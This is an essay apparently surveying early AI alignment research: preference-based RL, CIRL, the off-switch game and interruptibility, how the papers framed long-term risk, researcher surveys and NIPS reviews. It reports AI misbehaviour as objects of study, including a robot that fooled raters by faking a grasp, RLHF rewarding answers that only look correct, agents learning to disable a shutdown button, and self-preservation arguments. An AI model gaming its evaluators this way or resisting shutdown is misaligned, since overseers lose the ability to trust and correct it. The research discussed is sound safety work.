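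The Pong agent is a small working example of the problem in Wiener's bottle factory, except that a person could have seen it at a glance and continued feedback would have corrected it before training ended.

### The debt to earlier preference-based RL

The basic method was at least five years old. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used comparisons in *APRIL* (2012) because they were working on swarms of robots. The desired behaviour was that of the whole swarm, so an expert could not write a reward function for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. The expert could, however, say which of two attempts was better.

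The APRIL algorithm shows the expert one complete run at a time, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. The algorithm sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the share of time spent in each cluster. It learns a weight for each cluster and values a run by the weighted sum of these shares. To pick the next run, it takes many sets of weights that fit the expert's answers and estimates how good the better of the new run and the best run so far would be on average. With about 15 comparisons from a simulated expert, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses in a simple model of cancer.

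In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short clips instead of complete runs, as Christiano and colleagues did later. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, and the expert comparing them was again a program. The algorithm assumed that the expert had a target policy and preferred whichever clip was closer to what that policy would do. On the hill-climbing problem, it took more than 500 random queries to match the results of 50 well-chosen ones.

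Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a model of how the environment works, which many earlier methods relied on. They learned a reward for each state and then trained the policy with RL, a structure close to that of the 2017 method. They used one comparison per round of training and simulated the answers from the true rewards.

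| | What the judge compares | What the algorithm learns | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | A complete run with the best so far | Weights for kinds of situation | Two small problems |
| Wilson and colleagues | Short clips from the same state | The expert's target policy | Four small problems |
| Wirth and colleagues | Complete runs | A weighted sum of chosen features | Small problems, including a grid world |
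| Christiano and colleagues | Short clips from different states | A neural network that rewards each step | Eight simulated robots and seven Atari games |

Christiano and colleagues presented scale as their main contribution, and Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) support that in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They found that nearly all earlier methods had been tried only on toy problems, where 5 to 40 comparisons usually sufficed. They credited Christiano and colleagues' method with greatly improving scalability, though it needed many more comparisons. The human time required did not rise in proportion, because a clip of one or two seconds is much quicker to judge than a complete run.

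The survey also shows that learning from real human feedback was not new. In one earlier experiment, a robot arm used a person's ratings and preferences to learn how to hand them a bottle while they sat, walked or ran. Another group trained a chess program on 2.12 million preferences derived from experts' notes on published games.

With the new method, agents learned from comparisons between runs with different starting points. The survey by Wirth and colleagues had listed such comparisons as an open problem, because the better-looking run may simply have had the better start. In the 2017 experiments, the two clips almost never started from the same state, and Christiano and colleagues told the contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

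Preference-based RL already had its own algorithms, test problems and practical uses before Christiano and colleagues connected it with long-term concerns. CIRL and the off-switch game had to introduce new models, whereas Christiano and colleagues' paper could compete on existing benchmarks. That made its results easy to compare with earlier ones, but also made the paper easier to criticize as incremental, as reviewers did.

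### Behaviour that people cannot judge

The experiments address only the part of the long-term concern that is about wrong goals, and they test it only on tasks where a person can tell good behaviour from bad by watching. The missing torque penalty shows how much the test depends on this. If the hidden reward had included this penalty, a robot could have pleased every viewer and still scored badly, and no number of comparisons would have helped, because viewers cannot see torque.

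OpenAI reported a case in which people watching a simulated robot misjudged whether it had grasped an object. They compared clips of its attempts, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Some of its random movements happened to look like a grasp, people preferred those clips, and RL reinforced those movements, so the robot didn't need a plan to deceive anyone.

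Because of the loss function, more feedback of the same kind would not solve this. If viewers cannot tell a real grasp from a fake one, they will call the two a tie or choose at random. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives both the same reward, and RL will favour whichever is easier to do. The allowance for random errors does not help either, because it assumes mistakes have no pattern. If every viewer makes the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference.

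OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because someone had noticed that the grasp was fake. The long-term concern is about systems whose actions people may be unable to check. Applying the same fix to them would require knowing in advance what the viewers were missing.

The "can't tell" button creates a related gap. The program discards these answers, and the Atari instructions asked contractors to use the button as little as possible. Behaviour that people find hard to judge is therefore either missing from the data or represented by guesses. The reward model still assigns that behaviour a reward by extrapolating from clips that were easier to judge.

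The method also does not give the agent the off-switch robot's reason to defer. Disagreement among the reward models affects which clips people see, but the agent maximises the average of the models' predictions as if it were the true reward. In the hotel example, the agent would book whenever that average is positive, however much the models disagree. People can correct the agent because the training program keeps showing them clips to compare, and in the experiments the agent had no way to stop this.

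Developers now use the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models. In *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?*, Shekhar traces RLHF to the 2017 paper and describes it as the technique behind ChatGPT. Raters compare written answers instead of video clips, and those who cannot check whether an answer is correct may reward one that only looks right, as the viewers did with the robot's grasp.

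## What the abstracts and introductions say about long-term risk

The abstract of Christiano and colleagues' preferences paper does not mention any concern about future AI. It discusses communicating complex goals to RL systems and reducing the "cost of human oversight". The long-term concern appears only in two sentences of the introduction. The other three abstracts all mention some kind of danger, but only one makes it the main subject.

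### The four texts side by side

| Paper | Risk in the abstract | Risk in the introduction | Cited for the risk | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong | An operator presses a "big red button", which the agent may learn to disable | Last paragraph: a "superintelligent" agent may resist shutdown | Omohundro, Bostrom | A warehouse robot in the rain |
| CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Systems should pose "no unwarranted risks" | Opening quotation, then one sentence on "long-term implications" | Wiener, Bostrom | A robot vacuum cleaner, self-driving cars, making coffee |
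| Off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | First sentence: "potential risk from a misbehaving AI system" | First two paragraphs | Turing, Omohundro, Russell | Fetching coffee |
| Human preferences, Christiano and colleagues | None | Two sentences on "misalignment between our values and the objectives" of RL systems | Bostrom, Russell, Amodei and colleagues | Cleaning a table, scrambling an egg |

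Orseau and Armstrong's abstract describes a red button for stopping actions that are harmful "either for the agent or for the environment". In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the agent, so the phrase covers harm to people without mentioning them. They extend their result to "ideal, uncomputable" agents in the abstract's last sentence, but do not present these agents as a danger. The introduction starts with familiar failures, such as a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

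Orseau and Armstrong mention superintelligence only after listing their main contributions. They attribute the worry about it to "some people", put "superintelligent" in quotation marks, and immediately offer their theorem about an ideal agent as a counterexample. Their conclusion mentions a misbehaving robot and "irreversible consequences" but not superintelligence. The future work they call important there is on agents that people interrupt on a schedule, such as every night at 2 am, and that prepare for the interruptions.

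"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, opens with Wiener's warning about machines that people cannot interfere with. The same paragraph includes King Midas and a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it keeps dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. In the paper's only explicit statement about the far future, in the next paragraph, they write that a solution to value alignment has "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity", citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and "short-term utility" for the design of usable systems. They then discuss self-driving cars and personal assistants, and return to the larger theme only in the paper's last sentence, which refers to Wiener again.

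The off-switch paper is much more direct about long-term risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began its introduction with "150-plus years of debate" about the risks of misbehaving machines and quoted a 1951 radio talk by the mathematician Alan Turing, who imagined people keeping intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". They wrote that some people thought an AI had no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, and cited a 2015 press interview with Facebook's AI expert. They contrasted this view with Omohundro's argument that self-preservation follows from almost any goal. They added that switching off an advanced AI might be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, at Go. They also noted that the human and the robot in their game could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI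 systems together.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" introduced the long-term concern with the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Christiano and colleagues asked how anyone would write a reward function for this task, and pointed out that a simple one often produces behaviour that scores well without being what people wanted. They wrote that this difficulty "underlies recent concerns" about misalignment, and that being able to communicate people's actual objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. The version printed in the NIPS proceedings keeps both statements, along with a closing line about using powerful RL systems for "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Presenting the long-term concern as a larger version of the egg problem makes it easy to accept, but leaves out why a capable system might be hard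 to correct.

Citations alone would give a misleading picture of how openly each paper discusses long-term risk. The off-switch paper is the only one of the four that doesn't cite Bostrom's book, but it explains Omohundro's argument and builds a model to test it. Orseau and Armstrong cite Omohundro for a worry that their theorem answers. The CIRL paper cites Bostrom to support its claim that the problem is important, without giving his reasons.

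None of the four introductions mentions human extinction, and none estimates when very capable systems might arrive or how likely a disaster is. The strongest language comes from Turing, who predicts that people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species and calls the prospect a "new danger". A reviewer could therefore accept any of the papers without taking a position on the most disputed questions about AI risk.

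### How "value alignment" became a technical term

The CIRL paper is the only one of the four organised around the term "value alignment". Readers can trace the term's history before 2016 through the public writing of Stuart Russell, the paper's most senior author and a co-author of the standard AI textbook.

Russell (2014) explained the problem in terms of optimisation in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published on the website Edge that November. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. In Wiener's bottle factory, for example, the objective includes the number of bottles but not the owner's bank balance, so the best plan may be to spend all the owner's money on glass. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, published by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential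 risk, Russell wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values".

Russell recommended "research on value alignment" in his answer to the 2015 annual question on Edge, and he gave two reasons. The first was that machines more capable than people could lead to "species-ending problems" if their values didn't match ours. The second, which he called "much more immediate", was that domestic robots and self-driving cars would have to share many human values. His answer already included the coffee example from the CIRL paper (with tea for an English owner) and described the robot as learning its part in a "multiagent decision problem" in which the outcome is best for people.

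In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (Quanta Magazine, spring 2015), Russell called the phrase "provably aligned" deliberately provocative, because proof and human values seem incompatible. He hoped to prove that a machine would get most of people's values right, to the extent that their behaviour reveals them. He used "value alignment" when discussing a machine that covers the planet in paperclips, and he also discussed, under the same heading of human values, a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat for the children's dinner. He said one or two incidents like that would stop people buying such robots, so companies also had a strong commercial reason to work on the problem.

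The name "cooperative IRL" also has roots in talks about the far future. Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015) announced a recording of a public lecture in which Russell named value alignment as a key research problem. Russell's undated slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, share the lecture's title and list "Cooperative IRL" under "Value alignment". If they come from the 2015 lecture, the name is about a year older than the CIRL paper.

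The idea on the slide differs from the game that the CIRL paper defines. On the slide, the machine learns a reward function for several agents whose Nash equilibria are best for humans. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others. In the paper, both players receive the human's reward, which removes any conflict between them.

Russell also wanted the machine to be risk-averse, so that it would explore cautiously. The robot in the CIRL paper maximises expected reward instead. If an action were equally likely to be worth +10 or −9 to the human, and the robot could learn nothing more, it would act, because the average is +0.5. A sufficiently risk-averse robot would do nothing. In his answer on Edge, Russell had relied on risk aversion and very broad prior beliefs about human values to make machines consult people at length before doing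 anything serious. In the later off-switch game, the robot is similarly willing to ask, but only because of the value of the information it would gain.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the basis for an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures, divides research into short-term and long-term priorities. Its short-term section includes the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner as an example of a system that meets its formal requirements and still behaves badly. Its long-term section includes inverse reinforcement learning, corrigibility and "aligning the values of powerful AI systems with our own". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes up both the short-term vacuum cleaner example and the long-term topic of inverse reinforcement learning, and treats them as parts of a single value alignment problem.

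Once "value alignment problem" had a formal definition, researchers could use the term without mentioning danger. It occurs once in "The Off-Switch Game", in the related work section. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described it there as one actor having to align its value function with another's, which would fit two people as well as a person and a machine.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a robotics paper from the same Berkeley group, went further. It used "value alignment" in its title and as its first keyword, ahead of human-robot interaction and dynamic game theory. Its test was a cooking game like the one described earlier, in which only the person knows the recipe. With four recipes and a simulated person who made occasional mistakes, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time if the person chose informative actions and the robot expected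 this. With standard IRL, they did so 46% of the time. In a simpler example with two recipes, the robot "achieves value alignment" when it infers that the person wants soup and not salad.

Fisac and colleagues described the short-term and long-term challenges as "inherently coupled" and predicted that robots which understand their users better would help with value alignment for advanced AI. The cooking experiment does not test this claim. The robot considers only four possible goals, all harmless, and the person's true goal is always one of them. Using the term "value alignment" for both problems makes progress on the small one look like progress on the large one, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

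The other two papers do not use the term "value alignment". Christiano and colleagues wrote of "misalignment", and Orseau and Armstrong did not use the word "alignment" in any form. Use of the term varies more by author than by conference. The CIRL and preferences papers both appeared at NIPS, a year apart, but only the CIRL paper, which Russell co-wrote, uses it. If a paper doesn't use the term, that is therefore weak evidence that its authors were avoiding the subject.

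### The fields the papers claim

Authors also position a paper through the earlier work they discuss. The last column of this table shows how many references each paper gives for the risk itself or for earlier work on shutdown.

| Paper | Neighbouring research | References on risk or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | No related-work section; mostly RL theory and idealised agents | 4 of 20 |
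| CIRL | Inverse reinforcement learning, optimal teaching, principal–agent models | 2 of 26 |
| Off-switch game | Corrigible systems, cooperative agents, principal–agent models | 7 of 13 |
| Human preferences | RL from human ratings and rankings, preference elicitation, large-scale reward learning | 3 of 45 in the longer version |

Orseau and Armstrong compared their interruption scheme with "options", an established RL framework in which an agent follows a temporary policy. They covered the work on indifference and corrigibility in two sentences. Most of their other references are to convergence proofs and theories of ideal agents, which a reviewer would need to check the theorems.

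The CIRL paper makes the widest claim. "Value alignment problems are not intrinsic to artificial agents," Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote, citing a 1975 management article called "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". This is the employment comparison described earlier, based on what economists call the principal–agent problem. The comparison gives value alignment a respectable history unrelated to superintelligence. It also makes the problem sound less alarming, since employers have long lived with it, but they have not had to manage employees who could prevent their own dismissal, as an AI system might.

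The paper also cites a study of the Therac-25 accidents, in which a radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. This is the only reference to a real disaster in any of the four texts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to support the usability point that wrong assumptions about how people behave often expose software bugs. They argue that people who train robots will depart from the expert behaviour that IRL assumes.

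"The Off-Switch Game" opens its related work section with the heading "Corrigible Systems," which covers only three works, by Omohundro, by Soares and colleagues, and by Orseau and Armstrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated these as a line of research comparable to principal–agent models, which economists had studied for decades. A paper in the main track of a large conference thus presented one of the three, a workshop paper about shutdown, as ordinary prior work.

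The paper's keywords, by contrast, do not mention safety. The IJCAI page lists agent theories and models, coordination and cooperation, and cooperative games, all under multi-agent systems. But each keyword consists of an area followed by a topic, which suggests that the authors had to choose from the conference's own list. If that list had no entry for safety, the keywords reflect how IJCAI divided up the field and are little evidence of what the authors wanted to emphasise.

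Christiano and colleagues had the easiest task because they could place their work in the existing field of preference-based RL. Only the longer version of their paper includes the paragraph describing the method as an instance of CIRL, so the printed version's discussion of related work doesn't connect the method to research motivated by long-term risk.

### Toned down for reviewers, or written for the field?

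Researchers may have softened their concerns to get past reviewers. They knew that talk of risk could be unwelcome. Russell (2017) included "Don't mention risks, it might be bad for funding" on a slide headed "Reasons not to pay attention", and answered it with examples of fields where risk had mattered: nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, tobacco and global warming. Russell and colleagues had also reported that people called their research agenda "anti-AI", a label they rejected.

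Some of the wording fits this explanation. Russell had written about "species-ending problems" on Edge, but the CIRL paper called them "long-term implications." Orseau and Armstrong put "superintelligent" in quotation marks, which let them discuss the idea without endorsing it. Christiano and colleagues kept risk out of their abstract, the part most people read.

The alternative is that these researchers wrote as others in their disciplines do. The CIRL paper builds on earlier research by Russell, who had proposed learning rewards from behaviour in 1998, by Abbeel on learning from demonstrations, and by Dragan on robot movements that make a robot's intentions clear. Orseau had been publishing on ideal agents since at least 2011. They would probably have used the same formalisms even if no reviewer had ever objected to the word "superintelligence".

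Russell's public writing supports this view more than the idea of a disguise. Russell had already paired distant and immediate reasons on Edge, for general readers and with much stronger language about the distant risk, which suggests that the pairing was not just a device for winning over sceptical reviewers. Russell also used the Wiener quotation in an undated essay for BBVA OpenMind, to support the claim that "a failure of value alignment" is the most likely source of difficulty. What changed from Edge to NIPS was mainly the tone and proportion, and research papers are usually drier than essays whatever their subject.

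The papers differ partly because their subjects differ. A proof about teaching a robot, or an experiment with Atari games, makes sense without mentioning superintelligence. A game about a robot that disables its off switch is hard to motivate without explaining why a robot would do that. But subject doesn't explain the whole difference, because Orseau and Armstrong also wrote about shutdown and motivated it with an example about the weather.

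The two Berkeley papers come closest to a controlled comparison, since the same four people wrote both. They were much more open about risk in the later one. They may have expected IJCAI's reviewers to be more receptive than those at NIPS, the success of the CIRL paper may have given them confidence, or the later paper's topic may have required them to discuss risk openly. Because the conference, year and subject all changed, it is not possible to separate these explanations from the texts alone.

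Each paper states its long-term concern in the introduction and cites at least one well-known work about it, which rules out the strongest version of the charge, that the authors hid their concerns. In their acknowledgements, Orseau and Armstrong thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Berkeley group named the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter, among its funders. Reviewers may not have seen these acknowledgements, because authors often leave them out of a submission, but they appear in the published papers.

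The four texts cannot show whether their authors chose milder words than they would otherwise have used. That would take earlier drafts, correspondence with reviewers or the authors' own accounts. The texts also cannot show that restraint helped, because all four papers were successful and the comparison includes no rejected submissions. Restraint was not always necessary, since IJCAI accepted the off-switch paper, whose abstract begins with the risk from misbehaving AI and whose introduction begins with Turing.

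## What surveys show about researchers' views of AI risk at the time

If the four papers' authors softened their language for reviewers, they were guessing what those reviewers believed. Surveys of researchers who have published in the field offer a rough check on that guess, because conferences recruit most of their reviewers from this group.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey that most closely matches these papers in audience and timing. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded. It ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. UAI accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper in the survey's first week, and the first version of the CIRL paper came out that June.

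Respondents read a short excerpt from Russell's 2014 comment on Edge about capable systems that have the wrong objective and protect themselves. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by the Berkeley research group that helped run the survey, reproduces the excerpt. It mentions King Midas and dismisses "spooky emergent consciousness" as a concern, but says nothing about human extinction or when such systems might arrive. Respondents then rated the problem:

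| Is this an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it now, compared with other problems in AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

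70% thought the problem was at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% held both views. AI Impacts saw "broad support" for AI safety arguments in these results, which is fair for the first question but not for the second.

Respondents may have put a low value on the work because they thought it could wait. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Half also thought AI research done by AI was unlikely to make technological progress more than ten times faster within a few years. Someone who expects slow progress towards a distant goal can take Russell's argument seriously and still prefer to work on something else. Perceived ease does not explain the low value, since only 26% rated the problem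 easier than other problems in AI, while 33% rated it harder.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Forty-seven percent of respondents thought society should prioritise AI safety research more, and 11% thought it should prioritise it less. But the survey's definition of safety research included work on making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy, as well as long-term existential risks, so a respondent could want more of it without caring about superintelligence.

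Some respondents thought the public worried about AI because people misunderstood the research. When AI Impacts sorted 74 written answers on the most important misunderstandings, the largest group, 18%, said people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Another 15% mentioned the idea that AI will control or conflict with people, and 7% the idea that AI will go "outside its programming". Omohundro's audiences had raised much the same objection to the claim that a machine would preserve itself.

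### How much weight the answers can bear

Researchers with strong opinions about AI risk may be more likely to fill in a survey about it. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents, keeping the survey to about 12 minutes and leaving its subject out of the invitation. They also compared the careers of respondents and non-respondents. Respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for non-respondents. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but the differences matter a little more for peer review, because conferences usually choose senior researchers to oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions.

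The percentages are also less precise than they would be if all 352 respondents had answered every question, because each received only a random subset. For example, 118 people answered the question about misunderstandings. If about as many answered the questions on Russell's argument, the margin of error on the 63% would be about 9 percentage points. The result would still show a majority, but small differences between answers could easily be due to chance.

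The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Respondents asked directly for the chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task within 20 years gave a median answer of 10%. Others first considered several specific jobs, then estimated the chance that every occupation could be automated within 20 years. Their median answer was 0.01%, although automating every occupation should be no harder than automating every task.

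Critics have made a related complaint about the series of surveys that began in 2016. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 2016 survey also had close ties to the researchers behind the four papers. Three of its five authors had positions at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the Berkeley group, also supported the survey.

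Katja Grace, who led the surveys, has answered part of this criticism. She reports in *FAQ* that in 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that a committed minority produced the result, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, which was to the questions themselves.

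In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used an open-ended question in mid-2024 to ask more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. These low figures don't contradict the earlier answers, because many people will agree that a problem matters when someone describes it to them, even if they would never have named it first. In 2016, too, only 5% had put Russell's problem among the most important in the field.

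More than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

### Etzioni's poll and the argument over it

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, conducted a smaller poll to challenge Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In March 2016, AAAI sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom it had honoured for contributions sustained over, usually, at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

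| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, in an article subtitled with the claim that few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the Fellows would agree with Etzioni.

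In a reply that November, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that the poll contained no question about a threat. Etzioni had inferred the Fellows' views on danger from their views on timing. By that reasoning, Russell did not consider superintelligence dangerous, since he was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell pointed out that people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. They added that Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date, and that Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the typical expert did.

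Dafoe and Russell also argued that Bostrom had asked researchers about the threat and Etzioni had not. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller surveyed the 100 most cited people in AI, telling them in the invitation that the results would be used in Bostrom's book. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the respondents gave a chance of at least 15% that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. That figure combines two different outcomes, so it does not show how many respondents feared a catastrophe.

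Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference, because someone can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and hold any opinion about its dangers. But their suggested headline, that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, also went beyond the data, because the Fellows had said when they expected it, not how certain they were. Dafoe was not neutral, since he had also helped write the survey of NIPS and ICML authors.

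In a response printed below the reply, Etzioni conceded little about the poll and said that the article had "offered unique data". He did apologise for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. At least one senior researcher was therefore contemptuous of the best-known advocate of the long-term concern, though the poll did not measure how many others felt the same way. Most of the Fellows who replied thought superintelligence was a long way off, which fits the low priority that machine-learning authors gave to Russell's problem.

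### What a divided audience means for one paper

If a conference picked a paper's three reviewers at random from people who think like the respondents to the 2016 survey, the chance that all three would dismiss Russell's problem as unreal or unimportant would be 0.3³, or about 3%. The chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance that at least one would consider work on it less valuable than other work would be about 95%. Authors would therefore usually have faced at least one sceptic, but rarely three. The CIRL paper's introduction gives both a short-term and a long-term reason for the research, which would suit such a group whether or not its authors planned it that way.

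Conferences try to match papers with reviewers who know the subject, and specialists in inverse reinforcement learning may have thought about misaligned objectives more than the average author, or differently. The survey covered NIPS authors, so it is most relevant to the CIRL and preferences papers and less relevant to papers at UAI and IJCAI, which have their own communities. Grace and colleagues found that their respondents' median date for human-level AI, 2057, was close to the 2061 and 2065 that AI and robotics experts gave in another survey, but acknowledged that these groups might disagree on other topics.

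Reviewers' written comments are much better evidence of how they judged a paper than the survey, which measured what researchers thought of the problem rather than of a particular piece of work on it. Even a reviewer's exact opinion of the long-term concern would not reveal how they voted. A sceptic may accept a paper because its proofs are correct, while someone who thinks value alignment is important and very hard may object that a game about paperclips and staples leaves most of the problem untouched.

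The authors could not have relied on the survey either, because Grace and colleagues released their paper in May 2017, after the interruptibility and CIRL papers had appeared at their conferences. The interruptibility and CIRL authors had to use their own experience of the field to judge what to expect from reviewers.

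## What the public reviews say and how the papers were revised

NIPS put the reviews of its accepted papers online, which provides better evidence than survey answers for two of the four papers. Its website has four reviews of the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and three of the preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues. No reviews of the interruptibility paper from UAI 2016 or the off-switch paper from IJCAI 2017 are public.

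The public NIPS record includes the reviews but not the scores, the authors' replies, the reviewers' later discussion or the reasons for the final decision. Each CIRL review has a summary, an assessment and a statement of the reviewer's confidence. The preferences reviews are plain text, and the shortest is three sentences long.

### How NIPS judged papers in 2016

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed account of how the conference reached its decisions. Four of its five authors had helped to run the process. In 2016, the conference accepted 568 of its 2,425 submissions, or 23%, after 3,242 reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews.

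Earlier conferences had asked for a single score from 1 to 10. In 2016, reviewers gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for

- technical quality,
- novelty or originality,
- potential impact or usefulness, and
- clarity and presentation.

A 3 meant the paper was good enough for a poster, which the guidelines defined as the top 30% of submissions. A 4 meant the top 3%, and a 5 meant one paper in a thousand. Reviewers also had to justify their scores in writing and flag any fatal flaws. None of the criteria concerned the long-term consequences of AI. A reviewer could have raised them under potential impact, but the form had no question about them.

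Most papers had six reviewers. The area chair, a senior researcher responsible for 20 to 30 papers, picked one of them by hand. Software then chose two more from a pool of invited reviewers and three from a pool of authors who had volunteered, most of them PhD students. It ranked the candidates for each paper by

match = 2ᵇ × (text similarity + subject similarity) / 2

Text similarity compares the paper with the reviewer's own work, and subject similarity compares the topics the authors and the reviewer selected. The number b runs from −1 to 1 and reflects the reviewer's bid, which states how much they wanted to review the paper. The strongest bids could double a match or halve it. Reviewers made few positive bids, and 278 papers received two or fewer. The CIRL reviewers therefore probably worked on related technical subjects, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

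NIPS submissions received 5.6 reviews on average, but only four reviews of the CIRL paper are online. Either fewer people than usual reviewed it or the conference did not post every review.

Area chairs, not reviewers, decided in pairs which papers to accept, after reading the reviews and the authors' replies. The process hid the authors' names from reviewers but not from area chairs, who would have known that Russell co-wrote the CIRL paper.

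Shah and colleagues found that scores changed little after authors replied, so the missing replies probably did not change many reviewers' scores. The replies may still have mattered to area chairs, because one part of each was meant only for them. Even if the scores were public, they would be hard to interpret, because reviewers did not use the scale as the guidelines defined it and often gave several papers the same score. Reviewers disagreed less than in 2015, and the accepted papers showed no bias towards any research area.

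That last finding compares areas of research rather than ways of motivating a paper, so it is not direct evidence about how reviewers treated papers motivated by long-term risk. Shah and colleagues analysed scores and rankings and did not study the written comments. Their analysis also covers only 2016, so the preferences paper may have gone through a somewhat different process a year later.

### The reviews of the CIRL paper

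All four CIRL reviewers chose the middle level of confidence, meaning they had understood the paper reasonably well but did not claim to be experts. Reviewer 2 praised Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for a general framework that covers both IRL and optimal teaching, and Reviewer 3 thought the model could have practical impact. Reviewer 4 found the paper well written but called its contribution "doubtful" in both technical quality and novelty.

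The most common complaint was that the paper did not show the model to be useful. Reviewer 1 wanted an experiment with real data, because a simulated human on a grid was not enough to show that CIRL works in practice. Reviewer 2 asked whether teaching beat expert demonstration only because the robot saw a single demonstration. This is a good question because an expert who goes straight to the best spot shows the robot one good place, while several experts starting from different positions might show it more. The published experiment still uses one demonstration per game, which leaves the question open.

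Reviewer 4 also doubted that the model would apply in practice, citing the assumption that the human demonstrates like an expert. This looks like a misreading, because the paper argues against that assumption. The reason the reviewer gave applies to a different part of the model, where the human's reward depends on how well the robot learns.

Two reviewers criticised the mathematics. Reviewer 2 found some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy" and the results fairly straightforward. Reviewer 4 objected to two proofs in the supplementary material. One was the proof that a CIRL game reduces to a POMDP, which the reviewer considered either wrong or unclear. The proof relies on an imaginary coordinator who gives the human a decision rule. Reviewer 4 thought the claim that the robot can simulate this coordinator contradicted the coordinator's definition, because the coordinator's actions include a rule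 for the human.

The reviewer found a gap in the explanation, but the result holds. The coordinator never sees what the human wants, θ, and sees only what the robot also sees. The robot can therefore work out which rule the coordinator would give the human, although it cannot predict which action the human will take under that rule.

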